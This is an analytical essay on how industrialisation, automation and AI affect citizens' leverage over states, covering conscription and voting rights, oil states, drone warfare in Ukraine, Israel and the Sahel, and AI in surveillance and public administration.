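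The lack of a jump in 1789 is surprising because France raised 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak. But that was 2.7% of the population, and the rate fell back to 1.7% a year later. Napoleon returned to a system in which the rich could pay someone to serve in their place. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's largest. Nationalism may still have made people more willing to fight. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism and found that it was associated with larger armies only where railways were extensive. Longer railways were also associated with universal conscription, which Austria adopted in 1868 and Russia in 1874.

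The railway result is easier to interpret as cause and effect than the missile result. Onorato and colleagues cite work by Dan Bogart showing that governments under military threat mostly took over existing lines, and that countries which did so then built less new track than countries that left railways in private hands. This is evidence against the possibility that track and troops grew together simply because governments that expected a war built railways for it. Britain provides another check, since trains help an army much more than a navy. Between 1813 and 1917 the British navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%. The effect also appears among 60 countries after 1816, though it is much smaller.

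The study has no similar way to separate the effect of missiles from everything else that changed in the same decades. The countries that acquired them were also building nuclear weapons and satellites, and they fought few wars that might have required a mass army. The estimated effect on army size jumps from 427,000 men to more than 3 million when the regression includes controls, and it disappears when the two world wars are excluded. Countries with missiles also weren't clearly more likely to give up conscription. The study is therefore good evidence that a technology can make governments need many more soldiers, but much weaker evidence that one has made them need fewer.

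### From soldiers and workers to voters

A government that needs a large army does not have to hold elections. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, Russia in 1874 and China in 1953, none under a freely elected government. Rulers can also reward people in other ways, such as with land. The Chinese communists broke up landlords' estates in the 1940s, while still fighting for power. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in wartime than other states did. But this may only mean that voters are more willing to fight, and it is weak evidence on whether fighting won anyone the vote.

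The best-known theory of how people won the vote puts more weight on the threat of revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites shared power because promises of future help would not calm people who might revolt. Handing out money or cheaper bread would cost an elite much less, but people know that it could take everything back once the crowd went home. The vote is a credible commitment because it changes who will decide on taxes and spending in later years. Earl Grey, who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

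*Workers of the World, Unite!* tests the theory that the threat of revolution led states to widen voting rights, using European countries between 1820 and 1938. It measures the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries, because a country's own voting laws are unlikely to have caused them. The results strongly support the theory, with some evidence that war also led to wider voting rights. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives an example from 1848, when Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands brought in democratic reforms after revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

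Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are no more likely to be democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, because a general strike or an army mutiny can frighten a government even where few people own guns.

Peasants had rebelled for centuries without winning the vote, so the theory also has to explain why industrial elites gave way. Robinson and Acemoglu (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argue that elites concede democracy when repression would do them too much harm and nobody believes their promises. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* explains why industrialisation makes elites more likely to concede. Poor voters in farming societies tend to want land reform, and land is easy to seize and divide, whereas a factory is worth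 much less in pieces and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Incomes also tend to be less unequal in industrial countries, so voters demand less drastic redistribution, and employers benefit from the schools that taxes pay for. Repression also becomes harder, because workers in cities can organise quickly, mass armies give them weapons, and unrest in one place can stop production in many others.

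People can be needed and still lack political power. According to *Landowners and Democracy*, the landowners who resisted democracy were often those who relied on a large supply of labour rather than on capital. In late nineteenth-century Prussia, landowning interests pressed legislators to keep the franchise restricted. Their estates could not have run without workers, but the workers had no safe way to withhold their labour. The bargain depends on people being able to withhold their labour safely as much as on their being needed.

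### What full automation would remove

Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo most of what made democracy acceptable to elites. Strikes and refusals to serve would be pointless if machines did the work and the fighting, so elites would risk less by using repression. Owners would also gain nothing from other people's schooling. Most people would live on welfare payments while a minority lived on investments, so voters would have stronger reasons to demand radical redistribution, making democracy more expensive for elites.

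An earlier model, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, leads to the same worry. Elites in the model are more likely to overthrow a democracy when inequality is high, because they expect high taxes. Poor voters would like to prevent a coup by promising to limit taxes, but they often cannot make the promise believable.

Garfinkel adds that democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries since states first appeared, but acknowledges that theories about why it spread are very hard to confirm. The long record is weak evidence by itself because industrial economies are as recent as widespread democracy. We can infer little about rich countries from centuries of dictatorship in farming societies unless the economic argument is right.

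Growth also gets too little weight in that argument. If automation made a country ten times richer, a tax of a few per cent could support everyone in comfort, and elites might prefer paying it to living with permanent unrest. But this would protect people's welfare, not necessarily their right to vote. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that offer basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, could be the most stable of all.

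Democracies may also have lasted because they performed well. According to Von Knebel, they have tended to grow faster than autocracies, win more of their wars and make better use of information. Automation might weaken each of these advantages. The loyalty of soldiers would matter less in an automated army, and AI might do much of the inventing under any kind of government. Von Knebel thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, since a dictator with AI could process far more of it than Soviet planners could. The evidence for these advantages varies. Von Knebel cites an estimate that income per head rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic, but studies disagree on whether democracies innovate more.

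### When nobody intends it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how governments could gradually become less responsive to their citizens without anyone planning it. It distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting, from the influence people have because the state cannot run without them. This influence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a state without it.

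Their chapter on states traces this influence through taxes, the security forces and the law. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and this reason weakens if most revenue comes from AI. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, and a ruler who mistreats the groups they come from risks a coup. Human officials and judges use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. Governments would replace people with machines in all three areas because machines would be cheaper and not take bribes, and because a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

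Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, an obvious remedy, would worsen the underlying problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. In many democracies they receive far more from the government than they pay in, and politicians court them anyway because they vote. But they live in states that still rely on other people's work, so their position does not show how a government would treat a whole population of dependants.

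*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness because if millions of people lost their incomes early, while governments still needed their votes and work, those people would have a reason and the means to slow automation.

### The comparison with oil states

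Some governments, known as rentier states, already live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than from their people's work. They have little financial reason to build schools, because an educated population adds little to their revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare automated economies to these states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out while AI keeps improving, and because an oil state still has to employ human soldiers and clerks. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue.

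Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviews the literature and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no evidence that dependence on oil and minerals undermines democracy or hinders transitions to it. Most earlier studies had compared countries with one another, so an effect of Saudi Arabia's history or religion could be mistaken for an effect of its oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, which removes the effect of any differences between countries that stay constant.

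Their method handles that bias better, but a later reanalysis of the same data concluded that each side was partly right. Timing may matter, because foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil until governments took it over, mostly in the 1970s. Many rulers had large oil revenues of their own to spend on staying in power only after that.

Ordinary people have also fared very differently from one oil state to another. Between the early 1970s and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, a country with similar resource income per person. Drago and Laine quote these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman's record contradicts theGDP-style picture in *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the output of AI models and describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman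 and Venezuela as living in "abject poverty". Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, the comparison supports the bargaining theory but weakens the claim that rulers who get their money from elsewhere will inevitably neglect their people. Drago and Laine accept the Omani case but doubt that such concessions would survive once AI made revolts easy to detect and stop.

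Institutions that existed before the money arrived seem to matter a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it struck oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

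Norway remained a democracy after its oil windfall, which is encouraging for other rich democracies because they too would have working courts and parliaments when advanced AI arrived. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs its people. About 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army. Remaining a democracy would be harder if the government needed nothing from its people.

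### Soldiers who refuse and populations that resist

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that rulers, including dictators, have depended on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. An automated police force and army that obeyed one person would remove that dependence, which may be the most dangerous change of all. This would require far less than automating the whole economy, and it could happen while most people still had jobs.

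Armies are some way from that point. In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) describes an attack near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade took Russian positions using ground robots and aerial drones, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Severini argues that robots will eventually end desertion and mutiny, which have always given citizens some hold over their rulers. At Lyptsi, though, soldiers piloted the machines remotely and could still have refused an order.

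*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 online essay, argues that states may no longer need popular support to be militarily strong. One reader replied that winning battles is easier than governing afterwards, because modern economies produce little for an occupier the population rejects, and insurgents can sabotage mines and power lines for years. The reader doubted that any practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel the people who lived there.

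The disagreement depends on that condition. A government that needs its population's labour harms itself by killing or expelling people, but if it needs only the minerals under their land, the remaining restraints are moral and diplomatic. The objection therefore holds up well under partial automation, when factories and repair crews still depend on people, but less well under full automation.

Rulers might also fail to control their machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern by threats and appeals to loyalty, neither of which works on software, and automation would leave them with more unemployed and angry citizens. But if a regime lost control of its automated army, control would not necessarily pass to its citizens.

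### Laws and habits that outlast their causes

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but both kept universal suffrage and large public spending on pensions and health care. Rights and social spending can therefore outlast a state's need for conscripts, which suggests that this need was not the only reason governments granted them.

The strength of this evidence is debatable, because both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and both could have brought conscription back in a major war. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also predicts some persistence, since the vote could calm unrest only because it was hard to take away later. Once people have the vote, they use it to keep it. Courts, parties and newspapers also grow up around elections, and the people who work in them have a career interest in defending the vote.

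Legal rights have limits, however. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish the power people have by law from the power they actually hold through money, organisation or arms. A new constitution changes legal power but may leave actual power unchanged. Full automation would leave citizens' legal rights intact but remove much of their ability to punish a government that ignored those rights. Von Knebel cites a study of past cases which found that only about a fifth of democracies that had started to become more autocratic avoided breaking down. It also found that economic development made this process less likely to start but did not help to stop it.

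*Position* argues that governments should introduce taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to do so. The history of voting rights supports that advice, since people won lasting rights while they could still threaten to withhold something. A public stake in AI companies, or a constitutional right to a share of their profits, would likewise be easier to win while workers can still strike than after machines have replaced them.

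### Weaker citizens, same states

Governments could treat their citizens very differently without changing the state system. Equatorial Guinea's government neglects most of its people, yet the country has borders, embassies and a seat at the United Nations like any other state. A world of automated dictatorships could still consist of sovereign states, many of them in firmer control of their territory than today's governments. Even in the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where AI systems make the real decisions and officials only appear to, the AI systems still run a territorial state. None of these arguments is a reason to expect another kind of political unit to replace the state.

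Automation could weaken the national part of the nation-state more than the state itself. Governments began claiming to represent a people at about the time they began to need that people's active support. If automation ended that need, rulers might keep the flag and the anthem out of habit, but they could also go back to ruling in the name of a dynasty or a party.

Changes inside states could affect relations between them. If governments that spent less on their citizens could spend more on AI and weapons, they might gain power relative to other states. The rule against conquest could also weaken. States rarely annex their neighbours partly because hostile populations are expensive to govern and modern wealth depends on people's cooperation. An automated state that wanted only a neighbour's copper or farmland would not need that cooperation, although it would still have to defend the territory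 against any residents who could build or buy drones.

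## Whether cheap autonomous weapons weaken control of territory

Armed residents can make trouble for any government, including an automated one. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. A government can keep this monopoly despite murderers and smugglers, which every country has, as long as it decides who may lawfully use force and can usually defeat or punish everyone else who does. Where it can't, it has lost the monopoly, even if other governments still recognise its borders.

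Distance has helped governments protect what they hold. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general, observed that an attack weakens as it moves deeper into enemy territory, citing Napoleon's invasion of Russia. A large state could therefore keep its bombers and command posts far from the border and assume they were safe. Stephen Sims argues in The New Atlantis that small AI-guided drones have ended this protection. An attacker can hide them in an ordinary truck, perhaps without the driver knowing, and launch them beside the target.

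Drones are also cheap enough for rebels and even individuals to buy, so Sims expects weak states to lose territory. Those states would still legally hold the lost regions, but companies or warlords would provide whatever security existed there. The companies would resemble the Hudson's Bay Company, which once raised militias and enforced laws across much of British North America. Strong states would respond with harder borders and closer surveillance, and the working state system would shrink to a few powerful countries.

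Territorial depth protects a state against foreign attackers, but rebels usually live in the country they are fighting over. Governments have held them back mainly with better weapons, especially aircraft. Drones might weaken both protections, but the evidence about foreign attackers is quite different from the evidence about rebels.

### Ukraine and Israel, June 2025

Both of Sims's examples are attacks by foreign states. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers at their bases with 117 small drones that it had brought near the bases in trucks. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports Ukraine's own figures of 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed and losses of up to $7 billion.

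Independent estimates are much lower. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) counts 11 bombers and one cargo plane destroyed, based on statements by foreign officials and image analysis. Seven of the bombers were Tu-95MS, of which Russia had roughly 52. *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that American officials thought about 20 aircraft were hit. The attack on one of the five bases failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (Janes, 2025). Still, all the aircraft known to be destroyed were at two bases, one in Siberia and one in the far north, where distance should have protected them.

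AI played a limited part in the operation. Sims writes that Ukraine used photographs of an old Tu-95 in a museum to train the drones to recognise the bomber and its weakest points, and that the drones flew by themselves before human pilots took over. But President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, The Insider reports. The software may have improved the drones' aim, but it didn't let a few people control a large swarm.

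Israel attacked Iran twelve days later. Its agents had smuggled in parts for hundreds of quadcopters in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, according to reports summarised in FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025). Sims credits these drones with destroying Iran's radar systems and many missile sites, and CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* also reports that they hit radars. CEPA, a think tank that studies defence technology, concludes instead that the agents probably used Spike guided missiles against the radars and air-defence launchers, and small drones against Iran's ballistic-missile launchers. If so, the agents did not use their cheapest weapons to disable Iran's air defences, which was the operation's most important job.

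They also did not do most of the damage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) records that some 200 fighter aircraft took part in the opening attacks and used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets. Israel used AI mostly in offices. An intelligence officer quoted in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) said it helped staff sift large amounts of data when choosing targets. People still recruited the spies and compiled the list of generals.

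Both operations show that a capable state can strike deep inside another without crossing the land between them. They are weaker evidence that a small group could do the same, because Ukraine prepared for 18 months and Israel for at least three years, each with a professional intelligence service. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* notes that such an attack cannot be repeated until the attacker rebuilds the network behind it. Neither attack took any territory, and Sims concedes that Ukraine's raid did not change the fighting at the front.

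### Insurgents in the Sahel

The best evidence on rebels comes from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, used a quadcopter to drop two home-made bombs on a rival militia in Mali, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to data from the conflict monitor ACLED published in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist group, bring the total to 235 across four countries.

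The drones cost a few hundred dollars each. The separatists say that Ukrainians taught them to use attack drones in a 30-day course in 2023. Corey-Boulet and colleagues conclude that insurgents have taken away governments' air superiority. Insurgents' drone strikes are still few by the standards of a war between states. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho, 2026) reports at least 100 drone strikes a day on Ukraine, though the counts for insurgents and for Ukraine may not be strictly comparable.

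Mali lost territory in April 2026, when the separatists and JNIM attacked together and took Kidal, the main town of the far north, from the army and Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force. The attackers used drones, and a Ukrainian operator said that Ukrainians had helped to take the town. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) doubts that their help was decisive, since about fifteen specialists could not transform the fighters' training or the way they fought.

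Kidal's history also suggests that drones should not get most of the credit. The army retook the town only in November 2023, after rebels had held it for most of a decade. The separatists first used attack drones in July 2024, so they had previously kept the government out without drones.

The army and Africa Corps then recovered Kidal on 6 October 2026. Associated Press' *Mali says its forces have retaken the northern rebel stronghold of Kidal* (2026) reports that the separatists said they withdrew without a fight and partly blamed Russian air power. Air support for the government evidently still mattered. But a month later the army had advanced no further in the region, according to allAfrica's *Un mois après la reprise de Kidal, pourquoi l'armée n'a plus progressé* (2026). Drones probably helped to deprive Mali of an important town for more than five months, and they may be making the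 rest of the north harder to recover. Nobody can separate their effect from the alliance between the two rebel groups or the weakness of the army.

Sudan's government has lost far more ground since 2023, to a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* reports that both sides have used drones to gain ground. However, the paramilitaries did not simply buy theirs commercially. Goxho describes supply routes that allegedly run through Chad and Libya, with the United Arab Emirates as the main backer. Foreign states also influenced the war in Mali, where Ukrainians trained one side and Russians fought for the other. In both countries, drones have given outside governments a cheap way to weaken a rival or its ally. This changes how states fight one another as much as it shifts power away from states.

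Governments have also bought drones, but Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* finds that they have not dramatically shifted the balance for African armies. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage. Both findings can be right, because armies that already had jets and helicopters gained little from another kind of aircraft, while their enemies had no aircraft before drones.

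Almost all of this evidence concerns cheap weapons rather than autonomous ones, because people steer most of the insurgents' drones by video. Autonomy would remove two of their limits. A group could launch more drones than it had trained pilots, and a drone that needed no radio link would be immune to jamming, which is one of the cheaper defences. There are early signs of the second change. Goxho cites a February 2026 UN report that Islamic State's West African branch assembles drones from imported parts and uses offline AI tools to help them evade detection and jamming.

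### Cheap attacks and expensive defences

So far, defenders have often paid far more than attackers. During Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in March 2026, a Shahed drone cost about $50,000 to build, and a Patriot missile to shoot it down cost about $4 million. Goxho estimates that defenders spent $20 to $600 for each dollar Iran spent on drones, depending on the interceptor. A common reply is that defences will get cheaper too. People in the Kharkiv region of Ukraine already hang nets to catch drones, and the software that guides a drone to a truck could also guide an interceptor drone to an attacking one.

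That ratio exaggerates the defenders' problem because it leaves out the value of what they were protecting. On 10 March a drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi, and the owner shut a refinery that can process 922,000 barrels of oil a day. Spending $4 million to prevent that is worthwhile. The main difficulty was having enough missiles, since the United Arab Emirates detected more than a thousand drones in the first week of March alone. But only a state with factories can attack on that scale, and the Emirati government did not lose control of any territory. Mali's government faces far fewer drones, but it cannot afford Patriot missiles.

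Cyberattacks also work at any distance, and AI has made it much easier to find the software flaws they rely on. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, but that share has hardly changed, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled too. Hackers can badly hurt a government by shutting down a port or a tax office, but they can't take its place without people on the ground.

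Cheap weapons have also spread before without ending the state. In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members. It drove the United States to pull its marines out of the city within months, but both the United States and Lebanon, a weak country, remained states. The Kalashnikov rifle had larger effects. It helped guerrillas defeat colonial empires, and the winners then set up their own states, including Mozambique, whose flag still shows the rifle.

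Sims thinks drones are different because they let small groups paralyse infrastructure far behind the lines. Truck bombs could already do some of this, but they usually needed a driver willing to die or able to park near the target. A drone can fly over the wall while its operator stays at a safe distance, so sustaining a campaign could take far fewer committed people. This is a good reason to expect more attacks, but it doesn't follow that the attackers could govern the places they attack, which would require them to settle disputes, collect taxes and keep other armed groups out.

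### Whether military AI needs institutions

Small groups may also struggle to make full use of military AI. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) describes the AI of that time as a tool for prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information, such as what a picture shows. Prediction is useful only when an organisation also has good data and has decided what it wants to achieve. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

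Companies can meet both conditions because they work under stable laws, with shared technical standards and fairly clear goals. War undermines both conditions because enemies deceive each other, battles rarely repeat themselves, and even people on the same side disagree about which targets are legitimate. Lindsay therefore expected automation to work best in routine military work such as logistics and intelligence analysis, and expected armies that relied on AI to need more skilled people. He did not compare states with armed groups, but his argument implies that states will gain the most, because they have most of the records and trained staff that automation requires.

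The strikes of June 2025 fit this well. Ukraine's drones had to recognise known types of aircraft parked in the open, and Ukraine could collect photographs of those types in advance. Israel used AI to sort intelligence, one of the uses Lindsay thought most promising, and people chose the targets.

Lindsay's broader scepticism has held up less well. He wrote that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away and called artificial general intelligence science fiction. AI models now work as agents as well as making predictions. Drones cause about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to Goxho, although people still steer many of the drones.

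The claim about institutions has held up better, but it is incomplete, because developing an AI model or a good attack drone takes a large organisation, while a much smaller one can use the finished product. The separatists in Mali learned in a month what Ukraine had worked out during a major war. Armed groups can also download open-weight AI models, so they can use a good deal of what other people's institutions have produced. It is much harder for them to acquire a network of spies inside an enemy's air force or a working system of courts in this way.

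### The states most at risk

Cheap autonomous weapons most threaten governments that already had a weak hold on part of their territory. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have relied on a few expensive aircraft and isolated bases to hold regions where they provide few other services, and insurgents can now threaten those aircraft and bases with attacks that cost a few hundred dollars each. Sims adds parts of Yemen and Pakistan to the list. Drones are rarely the original cause of weak control. Somalia's government, for example, lost control of the country in the 1990s, when its opponents had only rifles and pickup trucks with mounted guns.

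Small, rich states such as the United Arab Emirates face a different danger. Their police control the streets, but much of their income depends on a few refineries and ports that are easy to find and hard to replace. A long campaign of strikes could make them poorer, or more dependent on a larger country for interceptors. Large states with strong administrations have lost some of the safety that distance gave them, and they will have to pay for shelters and guards at bases that once needed neither. But the strikes in June 2025 did not bring Russia or Iran close to losing a province.

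A group that takes a region from a government may form another state. The Azawad Liberation Front wants an independent state, which would add a member to the state system. JNIM is a harder case because it belongs to a movement that rejects national borders. But Islamic State also rejected them, and it still set up courts, imposed taxes and called itself a state in the land it took. It also flew armed quadcopters at the height of its power in Iraq and Syria, but lost all that territory to governments and their allies.

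The balance could change if machines became able to hold ground as well as attack it. A group with enough of them might then police a province where it had few supporters. But it would need thousands of robots, spare parts and electricity, which states and large companies are best able to supply.

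## What AI does to government administration and surveillance

A government that controls a province still has to run it. Its officials must find out who lives there and what they earn, constantly decide individual cases, and carry out orders that some officials dislike. Shortages of information, staff time and obedience have limited what every state, including dictatorships, could do.

Governments can only tax or regulate what they can observe. Registering births or requiring company accounts makes a society easier to observe, or more "legible", as the political scientist James C. Scott called it. Governments are also limited by their officials' time. As Herbert Simon pointed out in his work on organisations, officials can weigh only a few options and can't spend long on any one decision. The third limit is that officials never obey completely, since one who finds an order cruel can lose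 the file or apply the rule gently. AI could loosen all three limits, just as automated armies would remove a ruler's dependence on soldiers who might refuse to fire.

Easier monitoring has made governments bigger before. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Because railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, the economists could compare places where politicians could easily monitor distant officials with places where they could not. Easier monitoring led to a larger federal bureaucracy, while offices that were hard to monitor tended to be small and staffed through personal trust. Hammond adds that AI might instead reduce the number of officials, because software could check compliance without inspectors.

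### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. By society they mean people's ability to organise outside government, for example in unions, churches, companies or clans. A state that is too weak (the "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state) cannot protect people from violence, while one that is too strong (the "despotic Leviathan") can abuse them without anyone being able to stop it. Countries stay in the corridor between these conditions through a constant contest in which citizens both demand more from the government and resist it.

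In this theory, a state can be decentralised without being weak. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose 26 cantons run many of their own affairs under reliable common institutions, with Afghanistan, where mountains and clan loyalties have kept the state weak and given the Taliban an opening to supply order.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across most intellectual tasks. They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

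AI increases the state's despotic power by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Police now mostly look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but a model could monitor every feed continuously. Governments could then enforce existing laws more strictly and monitor behaviour they had previously ignored. Many laws are tolerable only because enforcement is patchy. For example, in 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it routinely and seldom get a ticket.

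The state could become absent if citizens and companies use AI to outpace it. They could build financial structures too complex for a tax office to follow, invent convincing false identities, or generate more activity than regulators can track. Digital payments have already helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, but Bitcoin has also given money launderers a new tool.

The corridor helps organise these dangers, but it predicts little by itself, because nobody has a common scale for the power of a state and the power of a society. A state could also be too strong in some ways and too weak in others, with police who can find any protester and a tax office that cannot understand a wealthy person's partnerships. The result probably depends on where a country starts. Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to their societies, because constitutional rights and slow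 procurement limit them while private bodies adopt AI quickly. An employer or a landlord, for example, can demand monitoring that a court would forbid the police to carry out. Authoritarian governments face fewer constitutional and procurement limits.

The economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors reported in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The effect could be larger now, because models that can also read messages and summarise a person's contacts would do work that once required many secret police officers.

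### The official, the agency and the vote

Bullock and colleagues divide government into individual decisions, the organisations that make them, and the democratic process that sets their goals.

Tax audits are one example of an individual decision that AI could change. The United States pays a tax credit to low-paid workers, and its tax agency audits claimants at a high rate, partly because their returns are simple enough for rules-based software to open a case and take it through the audit process automatically. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could take account of unusual family circumstances and work through the complicated returns of the wealthy. But the agency would have to choose to use it that way, and wealthy taxpayers will have their own AI accountants.

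AI could speed up a change in how government agencies are organised that began decades ago. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described "system-level" bureaucracies, in which software decides routine cases and officials mostly maintain the software. Dutch student grants were one of their examples. Bullock and colleagues imagine an agency that consists of a single AI system, which copies itself whenever work piles up, and a more traditional one in which separate AI agents fill the posts that people hold today. Both could be faster and more consistent than human offices, but the danger is that they would concentrate control. A minister who wants ten thousand clerks to apply an unlawful policy needs most of them to cooperate, but might need only a few people to change an automated agency's instructions.

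A better model doesn't always improve an agency's work, however. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of software that helped a tax department find bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. The American government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, most of which sorted data, made predictions or supported a human decision. For this kind of use, an agency's habits may limit the benefit more than the quality of the model does.

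"Digital twins", AI models that imitate individual citizens and vote or comment for them, could change the democratic process. Researchers have built crude versions from people's demographic details and their choices between pairs of policies. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that represented its owner correctly 99% of the time would be a reasonable proxy when the owner lacked time to study an issue. But if a shared bias in the underlying model pushed the errors in one direction, they could decide an election won by half a percentage point, and no single voter would see anything wrong. People also change their minds by arguing with one another, and a twin trained on last year's opinions would not do that for them. The best results so far are for simple ballots and for totals across many voters, which are much easier tasks than representing one person well.

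### One claim, from clerk to model

Suppose Maria, who cleans offices for two employers, applies for help with her rent. The rules exclude anyone who earns more than a certain amount in a month. She went over the limit in March, but only because one employer paid two months' wages together.

A clerk who reads Maria's payslips might notice this, phone her employer and approve the claim. The clerk would be using discretion, because the rule wasn't meant to exclude her, even though its wording does. If the clerk refuses, Maria can appeal to a tribunal, which can ask for reasons. A supervisor can also discipline a clerk who keeps getting such cases wrong.

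Now the office gives the clerk a decision tool. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a real one, Avola. Its entry in a public register of algorithms states that the caseworker always has the final say, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may regard software that "implements the law" as neutral, and their managers may encourage this view. In Maria's case, the tool compares her March income with the limit and recommends refusal. The clerk can accept the recommendation with one click. The clerk can still approve the claim, but that now means going against the recommendation and perhaps explaining why to a manager.

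In the last stage, an AI agent handles the whole claim. It gathers Maria's wage records, writes a decision and sends the letter within a minute. She may well do better than she did with the clerk, because a capable model can notice a double payment, doesn't tire and can check every file thoroughly. But if it misreads wages paid late, it will probably make the same mistake for everyone whose employer pays late.

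AI also changes her appeal. The model can explain its decision fluently, but researchers cannot yet be sure that a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If another copy of the model hears the appeal, it may repeat the error. Nobody can punish the model, so the minister, the agency and the supplier can each blame one of the others unless the law makes one of them responsible. Bullock and colleagues think that an agency could be held responsible for its AI much as it is for its staff. Maria could then sue the agency, but there would still be no official who might have been ashamed of the decision.

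Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how badly automated administration can go wrong, even with software far simpler than AI. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, wrongly treated many benefit claimants with irregular earnings as overpaid, and left them to prove otherwise. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people. Starting in 2017, tribunal members rejected some of the debts, but the department kept using the method until 2019. A right of appeal therefore protects the people who use it, but does little for everyone else unless a successful appeal forces the agency to reopen similar cases.

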